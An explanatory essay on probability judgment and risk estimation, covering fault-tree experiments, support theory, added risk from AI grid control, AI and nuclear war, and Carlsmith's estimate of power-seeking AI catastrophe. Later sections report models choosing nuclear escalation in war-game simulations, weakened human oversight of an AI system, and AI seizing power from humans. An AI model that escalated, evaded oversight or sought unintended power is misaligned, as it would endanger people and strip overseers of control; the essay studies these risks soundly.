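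Fischhoff and colleagues then tested professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and sixteen saw the first short one. Based on the answers of those who saw the full tree, the others should have put 44.1% under "all other problems", but they put 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems" and the students only 16%, though the comparison is rough with groups this small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports a milder reading, because it found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't fully correct for what was missing.

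The way a tree divides up causes also affects people's judgments. When Fischhoff and colleagues presented one branch as two, people gave it more importance. Adding detail to the branches had only small effects. An analyst who draws one branch for software faults and three for human error may therefore persuade readers that human error is the main danger, without writing anything false.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that people underestimate "all other problems" mainly because of availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Ambiguity contributed as well, because some causes fit more than one branch. If a tree has no ignition branch, for instance, a driver who thinks of a bad wire might count it as a battery problem. The study had people think up causes of failure, to see which ones came to mind, and sort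 causes into categories. It also varied how credible the story that came with the tree was, to test whether people kept "all other problems" small because they reasonably expected a tree to include the main causes. People did have clear expectations about what a credible tree contains, but these explained none of the error.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true, and not its rival B, is A's share of the total:

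judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out what the theory assumes about lists. If a general description A covers the same event as the list "A1 or A2", then:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Unpacking a description into a list of possible causes raises its support or leaves it unchanged, and judging the causes one at a time can raise the total further. Unpacking the rival description raises the rival's support, which lowers the judged probability of the first description.

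Suppose the power went out last night and the cause was a storm, an equipment fault, an operator's error or an attack. An engineer who considers each cause in turn sees nine units of support for a storm, three for a fault, two for an error and one for an attack. With all four in view, she gives the storm 9/15, or 60%. Now suppose a reporter asks her only whether it was a storm. She lumps the other causes together as "something else" and gives them half of the six units they would get separately. The storm's probability rises to 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. If colleagues who see the evidence as she does each consider one of the other causes, and also give the alternatives half their support, the answers no longer fit together:

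| Cause | Units of support | Judged with all four in view | Judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 9 | 60% | 75% |
| Equipment fault | 3 | 20% | 33.3% |
| Operator's error | 2 | 13.3% | 23.5% |
| Attack | 1 | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Total | 15 | 100% | 144% |

The least likely cause gains the most in proportion. Its estimate nearly doubles.

Doctors' estimates show this effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the chance of just one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. All four were also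 higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Redelmeier and colleagues attributed the excess to physicians focusing on the outcome that was named and neglecting the others. The physicians can't have forgotten that the other outcomes were possible, because they all know that a patient might live for five years.

People do not seem to inflate every probability they estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of 149 medical students for the chance that a patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half for the chance that the same patient would die there. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Support theory implies that the two should add up to about 100%, because with only two possibilities both groups weigh the same two descriptions against each other.

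In another of their experiments, memory may have mattered more. Junior doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. One group estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50%. A second group, whose list had three more diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. One of the three was appendicitis, a well-known cause of such pain. The estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

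More evidence doesn't necessarily improve these estimates. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier study in which people read about a murder with five suspects and estimated the probability that a given suspect was guilty. When the evidence against all five was stronger, the five probabilities added up to more. Brenner and Koehler's explanation is that people judging a strong suspect are less likely to consider the others one by one.

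### Lists that lower the estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. *Typical versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples made no difference and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai) gives an example from this research. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease", though both descriptions cover the same deaths.

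The proposed explanation is that people interpret general words narrowly. "A disease" may make them think of cancer and heart disease. If a list starts with cirrhosis, they think of that instead, and the words "or any other disease" do little to remind them of cancer and heart disease.

In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) measured the drop with 162 students in England and the United States. One question described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Other versions asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example and 44.6% with an untypical one. Two further groups studied a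 word list that included the example before answering the general question, and they averaged about 55% whichever example they saw. The untypical example therefore lowered estimates only when it was part of the question, not when people had merely been reminded of it. The experiment used only eight scenarios, one of which the researchers later excluded, so the size of the drop might not carry over to other topics.

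These results are compatible with the doctors' answers. A list seems to raise an estimate when it supplies a possibility that people would have missed, and to lower it when it draws attention away from likely ones. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai also found higher estimates overall for descriptions with more varied examples. One varied description had an Italian businessman travelling to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city", while the less varied version named Warsaw, Budapest and Prague.

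Some people judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, which is impossible. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found this mistake to be very common. They ruled out the possibility that people had read "A or B" as "A or B, but not both". People seemed to them to be averaging the two likelihoods, so that an unlikely B lowered the estimate when it should have raised it a little.

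Giving a small probability for each cause on a list can make the total risk seem lower, and averaging may explain this too. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea carried it, another read about seven kinds, and a third read about the same seven with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. The third group rated the infection as less likely, but the list without numbers did not have this effect. In some of their experiments, learning of an additional unlikely cause lowered the perceived risk even though it raised the real one. A safety report that breaks a 10% risk into twenty routes of 0.5% each could leave its readers less worried than one that gives only the 10%.

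### Causes that nobody has listed

For an old technology, a base rate can account for causes that the list omits. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills. That figure covers every cause of failure, including any that engineers never thought of. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976, were certain that they had solved the serious problems that came up during construction. The record of other dams would have given them a reason for doubt that they could not have found by inspecting their own list.

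A new technology has no such record, so its risk estimate consists of the listed causes plus a guess about the rest, and the guess is often left out. Slovic and colleagues reproduce a fault tree for nuclear waste buried in a salt mine. It has boxes for causes such as a meteorite, a volcano, accidental drilling and a badly sealed shaft, but no box for unlisted causes.

They also collected cases in which experts had missed a route to failure. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. People used DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects. After such a failure, analysts add the cause to the list for the next design. Early in a technology's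 life, they have learned few causes this way, so the residual category should be large when they have the least idea what to put in it.

Unlisted causes make up a larger share of the risk as engineers deal with the listed ones. If the listed causes have a 9% chance of producing a disaster and the unlisted ones 1%, the unlisted causes account for a tenth of the total risk. Once engineers have removed two thirds of the listed risk, the unlisted causes account for a quarter of what remains.

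Search and rescue teams routinely face this problem. They divide a map into segments, assign each a probability of containing the lost person, and assign some probability to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. Each time they search a segment and find nobody, the probability of the rest of the world should rise. A full search might have a 70% chance of finding a person who is in the area. If it finds nobody, a starting probability of 17% for the rest of the world should rise to 41%, but a starting probability of 5% should rise to only 15%, and the team may go on looking in the wrong place. Hill (2012) writes in *Cognition in the Woods* that the most common reason for a long delay in finding someone is that the person has left the search area and the planners have not extended the search soon enough.

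Hill gave 32 men with experience of search planning a fictional case about a missing deer hunter. Half of them went through five ways the hunter could have left the search area, and their average estimate of the probability that he was outside it rose from 19% to 22%. The other half went through the segments inside the area, and their average estimate fell from 16% to 14%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked. Because the hunter was fictional, one can't tell which group came closer to the truth. The effect was weaker than one would expect from the fault trees, perhaps because these planners had learned to always make a separate estimate for everywhere outside the search area.

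When analysts list every danger of a new technology they can think of, unlikely hazards may come to seem more probable, whatever the evidence, because talking about a hazard makes it easier to imagine. In the 1970s, leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, drew public attention to the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. Slovic and colleagues write that the researchers quickly regretted it. Scarier scenarios received more publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

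People can react the same way to published lists of AI dangers, and adding up separate estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten dangers, from engineered viruses to loss of control over AI systems, a 4% chance and adds them to get 40%. The sum counts some cases twice, such as one in which an AI system escapes control and then makes a virus. Each 4% may also be too high, because she judged one named danger at a time against a vague set of alternatives, as the physicians in Tel Aviv did.

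Even without such a bias, the random slips that raise estimates for rare events could inflate the sum. Ten events that never overlap and each have a true probability of 0.1% have a total probability of 1%. With a misreading rate of 10%, separate estimates for the ten events would add up to about 101% on average. A direct estimate for the whole group would average about 11%, which is still much too high but far closer to the true value.

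None of this raises the probability assigned to the residual category of unlisted causes. The forecaster's 40% could overstate the risk from the ten dangers on her list and still include nothing for a danger that nobody has described.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and to unpack the alternatives to whatever diagnosis they are considering. Lists of AI dangers usually don't unpack "no catastrophe", which could also come about in many ways. Developers might find the fault in testing, a small accident might lead governments to impose controls, or the systems might never become capable enough to do the damage. A forecaster who considers ten routes to disaster and none of these has unpacked only one of the two outcomes.

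## Can a technology raise a risk although naming it makes the scenario less likely?

A forecaster who has listed every way AI could cause a disaster still doesn't know how much safer the world would be without AI. Some of those disasters would have happened anyway, and AI may prevent other disasters.

Suppose a national grid under human control has a 2% chance of a national blackout each year. The operator is thinking of handing control to an AI system, which would change the yearly chances as follows:

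| Cause of the blackout | Without AI control | With AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Old causes alone, such as storms | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| AI errors alone | – | 0.5% |
| An old cause and an AI error together | – | 0.3% |
| Total | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The third row covers blackouts that take both, such as a storm that the grid would have survived if the AI system had responded correctly. Three different numbers now describe the danger:

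- Once AI runs the grid, the joint probability of a blackout and an AI error that contributes to it is 0.8%.
- The conditional probability of a blackout, given AI control, is 2.2%.
- The added risk, meaning the probability of a blackout with AI control minus the probability without it, is 0.2 percentage points.

The conjunction rule limits only the joint probability. If the operator has an even chance of installing the system, the overall chance of a blackout is 2.1%, and the chance of a blackout with an AI error is 0.4%. Under the rule, the 0.4% cannot exceed the 2.1%. The 2.2% can, because it assumes that the operator has installed the system. The rule also does not limit the added risk, which is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative.

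In a thousand years with AI control, the grid would have about 22 blackouts, compared with 20 without it. AI errors would contribute to 8 of the 22, or more than a third, although AI control would raise the total by only a tenth.

The two figures differ because AI control also prevents blackouts. The 14 blackouts from old causes alone would presumably have happened under human control too, which leaves 6 others that human controllers would have had. If human controllers would also have had blackouts in all 3 of the combined cases, AI control causes 5 new blackouts and prevents 3, an increase of 2. If they would have avoided all 3, AI control causes 8 and prevents 6, which is also an increase of 2.

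The joint probability is still useful because it shows how much the operator would gain by repairing the AI system. Eliminating AI errors would lower the chance of a blackout to 1.4%, while removing the system would only bring it back to 2%.

With other numbers, the same technology could be protective, or much more harmful than its own errors suggest:

| Version of AI control | Old causes alone | AI errors play a part | Total | Added risk |
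|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% | +0.2 points |
| Handles storms better | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8% | −0.2 points |
| Rarely errs, but the operator dismisses its experienced engineers | 2.3% | 0.2% | 2.5% | +0.5 points |

In the second version, AI errors contribute to 44% of blackouts, a larger share than before, but AI control makes the grid safer. In the third, AI errors contribute to only 8% of blackouts, and most of the harm comes from storms that the engineers who left would have known how to handle.

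### Comparing grids with and without AI

Nobody can observe the same grid in the same year both with and without AI control, so analysts compare different grids or different years. Suppose old grids have a 3% yearly chance of a blackout and modern grids have a 1% chance. Operators install AI control on all the old grids and none of the modern ones, and it lowers the old grids' risk to 2.8%. An analyst who compares grids with and without AI control would find 2.8% against 1%. AI control would seem to add 1.8 percentage points of risk, although it removes 0.2.

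The error can also make a technology that raises risk appear to lower it. If only modern grids installed AI control and their risk rose from 1% to 1.2%, they would still look far safer than the old ones.

Comparing grids that use AI with grids that don't gives the added risk only if both groups would have had the same risk without AI. They would on average if a lottery decided which grids installed it. Comparing a grid with its own past avoids the difference in age between the groups, but the weather or the demand for power may have changed in the meantime.

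### New ways to fail and new safeguards

A fault tree can show where the added risk comes from. According to Andrews and Lunt's *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, Watson, an engineer at Bell Telephone Labs, established the method in the early 1960s while working on the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. According to the NASA handbook, engineers needed only three trees for the Minuteman, one of them for an inadvertent launch.

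Andrews and Lunt use a simpler example, a system that responds to gas leaks. Two valves must close to isolate the leak, and a third must open to release the trapped gas to a flare. The system fails if any of the three sticks, so each valve adds an "or" to the conditions for failure. Either of two detectors can trigger the response, one by picking up the sound of a leak and the other by measuring the concentration of gas. Detection fails only if both detectors fail, so the second detector adds an "and".

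A new component therefore adds an "or" if its failure is enough to cause the disaster, and an "and" if the disaster now also requires the component to fail. AI control of the grid adds both. The "or" accounts for the 0.5% from AI errors alone. The "and" makes blackouts from old causes alone rarer, because some storms that used to black out the country now do so only if the AI system also errs.

The same component can add an "and" to one tree and an "or" to another. Suppose a gas detector misses 1% of leaks and has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm in any month. If the detectors fail independently, the results depend on how many of them it takes to trigger a shutdown:

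| What triggers a shutdown | Chance of missing a leak | Monthly chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A second detector that can trigger a shutdown by itself protects against missed leaks but causes more false alarms, so engineers often require a set number of sensors to agree before a shutdown.

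To find the added risk, an analyst can build a switch into the fault tree. Andrews and Lunt describe such a switch, called a house event, which is either on or off and can represent different design options. With the AI system on, the grid's tree gives 2.2%. With the system off, both as a source of errors and as a safeguard, the tree gives 2%, so AI control adds 0.2 points. An analyst who switches off only the errors will get 1.4% and may wrongly conclude that AI control adds 0.8 points.

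Engineers also rank components by their contribution to failure, but the standard rankings measure something else. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the failure probability that comes from combinations of failures that include a given component. For AI errors on the grid, it is 36%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because a combination of two failures counts fully toward each component's share. In Andrews and Lunt's example with four components, the shares are 66%, 37%, 27% and 13%.

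Birnbaum's measure is the probability that a system fails if a component is certain to fail, minus the probability that the system fails if the component is certain to work. This comes closer to measuring what difference the component makes, but it still assumes that the component belongs to the design, whereas added risk compares the design with one that never had the component.

### Safeguards that fail together

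In the gas system, an operator with a push button backs up the automatic shutdown. But the same computer triggers both the automatic shutdown and the alarm that alerts the operator to a leak, so if the computer fails, the system loses both protections.

In *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a formula for two safeguards that can fail from a shared cause:

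P(both fail) = (α₁ × Q)² + α₂ × Q

If each of two safeguards fails 1% of the time and 5% of those failures affect both, the chance of losing both is 0.059%, about six times the 0.01% it would be if they failed independently.

A shared cause can be hard to recognise. The NRC describes an emergency diesel generator that failed to start in a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. Nobody had recently painted the other generator, so the failure looked isolated. But the plant had neglected to check that equipment still worked after maintenance, which could have disabled either generator, or both, in some other way. In another document, the NRC counts the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island among the real cases of common-cause failure.

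Human oversight of an AI system is a safeguard of this type. Suppose the system that runs the grid issues a dangerous command in 5% of years, and the human controllers miss one such command in ten. This gives the 0.5% chance of a blackout from AI errors alone. If the controllers still oversaw the system but could see the grid only through its own display, they might miss half of the dangerous commands. AI errors alone would then cause a blackout in 2.5% of years, the total chance of a blackout would be 4.2%, and the added risk would rise from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

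### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

"An AI system launches nuclear weapons" is a narrow scenario. It could be extremely improbable even if AI made nuclear war considerably more likely.

Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI systems have no past nuclear wars to learn from, and an enemy could manipulate the data they receive. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

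Above all, Singer thinks political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. He also doubts militaries would see much benefit, because they want AI for finding and striking moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

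But he sees three ways in which AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war:

- Arms racing: governments treat AI as a contest in which second place means losing all power to act, perhaps permanently. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but Singer doubts that any leader would accept 16% of a rival's AI capability.
- Miscalculation: faked images, faulty analysis and overconfidence can mislead leaders. They can count a rival's missiles, but they can't count its AI capabilities.
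- Machine speed: AI helps new hypersonic weapons to manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later. A leader who once had 15 to 30 minutes to decide might have fewer than ten.

None of these requires an AI error at the moment of launch. They resemble the dismissal of the grid's experienced engineers, which made old causes of failure more dangerous. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) similarly warns that existing AI systems could flood leaders with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation. Slovic is one of the psychologists who ran the fault tree experiments with students and mechanics.

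Singer's mechanisms are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how large their effects are, and some of the harm might have occurred without AI. If engineers could have built a nearly as evasive weapon with older guidance software, only part of the lost decision time, and of the resulting risk, is due to AI.

Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023) does give numbers. Its author, Oliver Guest, thought that AI would make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely than if none of his four pathways had any effect. This is a relative increase. If the chance would otherwise be 10%, it would become 13%. Guest divided the increase among the pathways and gave reasons to doubt each of them:

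| Pathway | How it could lead to nuclear war | Share of the increase | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker retaliation | AI helps to find or disable a country's nuclear weapons, or leaders fear that it could, so one side strikes first | 45% | Missiles in silos don't depend on hiding |
| Delegated launch decisions | An AI system makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation and launches, or people trust its mistaken advice | 30% | Officials at expert workshops seemed to think such delegation would be crazy |
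| Worse information | Hacked warning systems, fake videos or influence campaigns mislead leaders | 20% | Leaders may not rely on sources that are open to such tricks |
| Autonomous conventional weapons | A clash or malfunction escalates, or the weaker side turns to nuclear weapons | 5% | Fighting between nuclear powers has stopped short of nuclear war before |

These are rough personal judgements, which Guest based mostly on reading from early 2022 and not on a formal model. They assume that AI does not transform the world in the meantime. Their biggest gap for calculating added risk is that he considered only ways AI raises the danger. If those pathways add 3 percentage points to a 10% risk of nuclear war, but AI also lowers the risk by 2 points by preventing some wars, the added risk is 1 point. If the wars it prevents would have added 4 points, AI makes nuclear war less likely overall.

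Singer and Guest disagree most about delegation. If Singer is right that delegation will not happen and that leaders won't blindly follow AI advice, Guest's 30% increase falls to 21%.

Governments have a motive to delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons to machines. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, since a threat is easier to believe if the country making it can't back down. Guest replies to this kind of argument that rivals would struggle to verify whether a country had delegated the decision, so bluffing might work just as well.

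History offers only weak evidence that a state would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. In the account of the Soviet "Dead Hand" that Guest finds most reliable, soldiers in a bunker decided whether to press the button, although writers often cite the system as a machine that could launch by itself. It was partly a safety measure, because the soldiers would survive a first strike and could still retaliate, so Soviet leaders did not have to rush into a launch on a warning that might be false.

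However, keeping the final decision in human hands doesn't guarantee an independent check. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems, but the safety frameworks to manage it do not yet exist. Singer's argument is therefore stronger against formal delegation than against excessive trust in AI.

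### The King's College simulations

Much of the recent alarm about AI and nuclear weapons comes from an experiment at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind for limited strikes in a war zone, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%.

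The 95% figure is the share of games in which either player used a nuclear weapon, so it is higher than the rate for any single model. Claude used one in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a less extreme option, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

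The rules of the game encouraged escalation. In each turn, both sides moved at the same time, and the side that escalated further gained territory. A large enough lead in territory won the game. GPT-5.2 also escalated more in games with a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17% of its games without one.

A different test produced very different numbers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked each model to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain the different results.

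Part of the gap comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's players made about 31 per game between them. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, players would use nuclear weapons in almost half of the games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

The models' answers also vary with small changes in the question, and even when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the crisis questions. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike in the same fictional crisis far less often when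 they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The 95% is therefore a conditional probability, and the condition includes one particular set of rules. For an AI model to start a nuclear war by its own decision, a government must first give it authority, and a severe crisis must then occur:

P(AI launch) = P(authority) × P(crisis given authority) × P(launch given authority and crisis)

Payne's games are evidence only about the last factor, the chance that a model with launch authority would launch in a severe crisis. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a government gives a model that authority, and a 1 in 20 chance of a severe crisis after that, then even a 95% chance of a launch in such a crisis would make the overall probability about 1 in 21,000. Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions" and that his scenarios are deliberately artificial. Jensen and colleagues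 note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions.

The simulations don't measure the added risk either, since that would require a comparison with people. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders didn't act under the rules of his game. Those rules rewarded escalation with territory, so human players might also have escalated. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their results, and they list this among their study's limits.

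The results are more relevant to models that advise humans. A model that readily suggests nuclear threats, or that changes its answer when asked again, could influence a crisis even without the authority to launch weapons. Its influence would depend on how much leaders trust it, which neither study measured.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay finds that Payne's games offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". In his own simulations, which use more realistic scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, nuclear use is usually limited and tends to come when one side is about to lose the conventional war in the region. Keay thinks such simulations could be stabilising, because leaders could use them to learn where escalation tends to get out of control before a real crisis.

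### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

The most direct way AI could prevent a nuclear war is by improving warning. Messmer writes that AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Warning systems are already partly automated, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

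The benefit depends on AI's position in the fault tree. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would involve only five, and he knew that the system was new. He decided the alarm was false and did not report an attack. Sunlight had triggered the alarm. A retaliatory launch would have needed both a false alarm and an officer who believed it, so Petrov's judgement belongs under an "and" in the fault tree.

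Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years, and the duty officer believes one false alarm in 20. A false warning then reaches the country's leaders about once in 200 years. Adding an AI filter that lets through one false alarm in ten, independently of the officer's judgement, would reduce this to once in 2,000 years. But if the officer stops judging the alarms and passes on whatever the filter lets through, a false warning will reach the leaders once in 100 years. That is twice as often as without AI, even though the filter catches nine false alarms out of ten.

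Messmer doubts that AI could learn to judge such alarms well, because there have been few nuclear crises to learn from and each depended heavily on its circumstances. A filter could perform well in peacetime tests and still fail in the kind of crisis it was designed for. A stricter filter would raise fewer false alarms but might miss a real attack.

AI could also lower the risk without being part of the chain of command. It might help inspectors verify arms control treaties, as Messmer suggests. Countries could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own nuclear systems. Concern about AI has also led to modest progress in reducing nuclear risks outside traditional arms control, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

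Leaders may respond to a technology's dangers by being more careful about where they use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) considers it plausible that AI will not increase the risk of nuclear escalation for this reason. He notes that the evidence either way is preliminary at best.

Comparing nuclear danger before and after militaries adopted AI won't show whether AI raised it, because much else has changed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor. China is expanding its arsenal, France plans to enlarge its own, and India struck deep inside Pakistan in May 2025. Perry World House attributes the treaty's end mainly to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up. Those pressures could make nuclear war more likely even while AI made it less likely, or they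 could make it hard to detect an increase that AI had caused.

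## Does an AI catastrophe need many conditions together, or would any of several suffice?

The chance that an AI model starts a nuclear war by its own decision is a product of three factors. Researchers have used similar products to estimate the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some describe catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen together, while others describe survival that way. A long list of uncertain conditions makes any outcome look unlikely, so the choice of which outcome to describe this way seems to matter.

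### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires a list of conditions to hold together. The report, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considers the danger that AI systems will seek power nobody meant them to have, because power helps with almost any goal, and that humans will permanently lose control to them.

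The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and its picture of the world is accurate enough to include what it could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold:

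| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
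| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. The 65% for a trillion dollars of damage applies only if the first three premises are true, and Carlsmith gave that a 21% chance. He put the next step at 40% because he thought a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, was a long way from the end of human power.

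When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Faster progress in AI would not be enough to raise the product above 10%, because the other five figures multiply to 7.9% even if APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2070.

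Carlsmith described the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. People might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Scientists might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that fell short of his definition of APS might seek power anyway. He thought such cases would add perhaps a percentage point or two. He left out catastrophes that don't centre on power-seeking AI, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

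The 5% is a lower bound only if his figures for the premises are right, so someone who finds them too high can consistently put the total below 5%. For example, Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading mathematical theorems about power-seeking in artificial agents face five challenges. A reader who relied on those theorems might therefore halve the 40% for the third premise, lowering the product to 2.6%. Halving the later figures for the same reason would count much of the same doubt twice, because he estimated them on the assumption that developers can easily build a power-seeking system by mistake.

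### Survival as the outcome with many conditions

Nate Soares of MIRI thought 5% was much too low. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, put his own numbers into a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix:

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
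| Unsafe ones take power from humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares required the same conditions to hold together as Carlsmith did and still got 77%. Their views on timing explain little of the gap between their estimates, since Soares would get 59% even with Carlsmith's figure for the first condition, which covers timing. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether humans could contain a failure.

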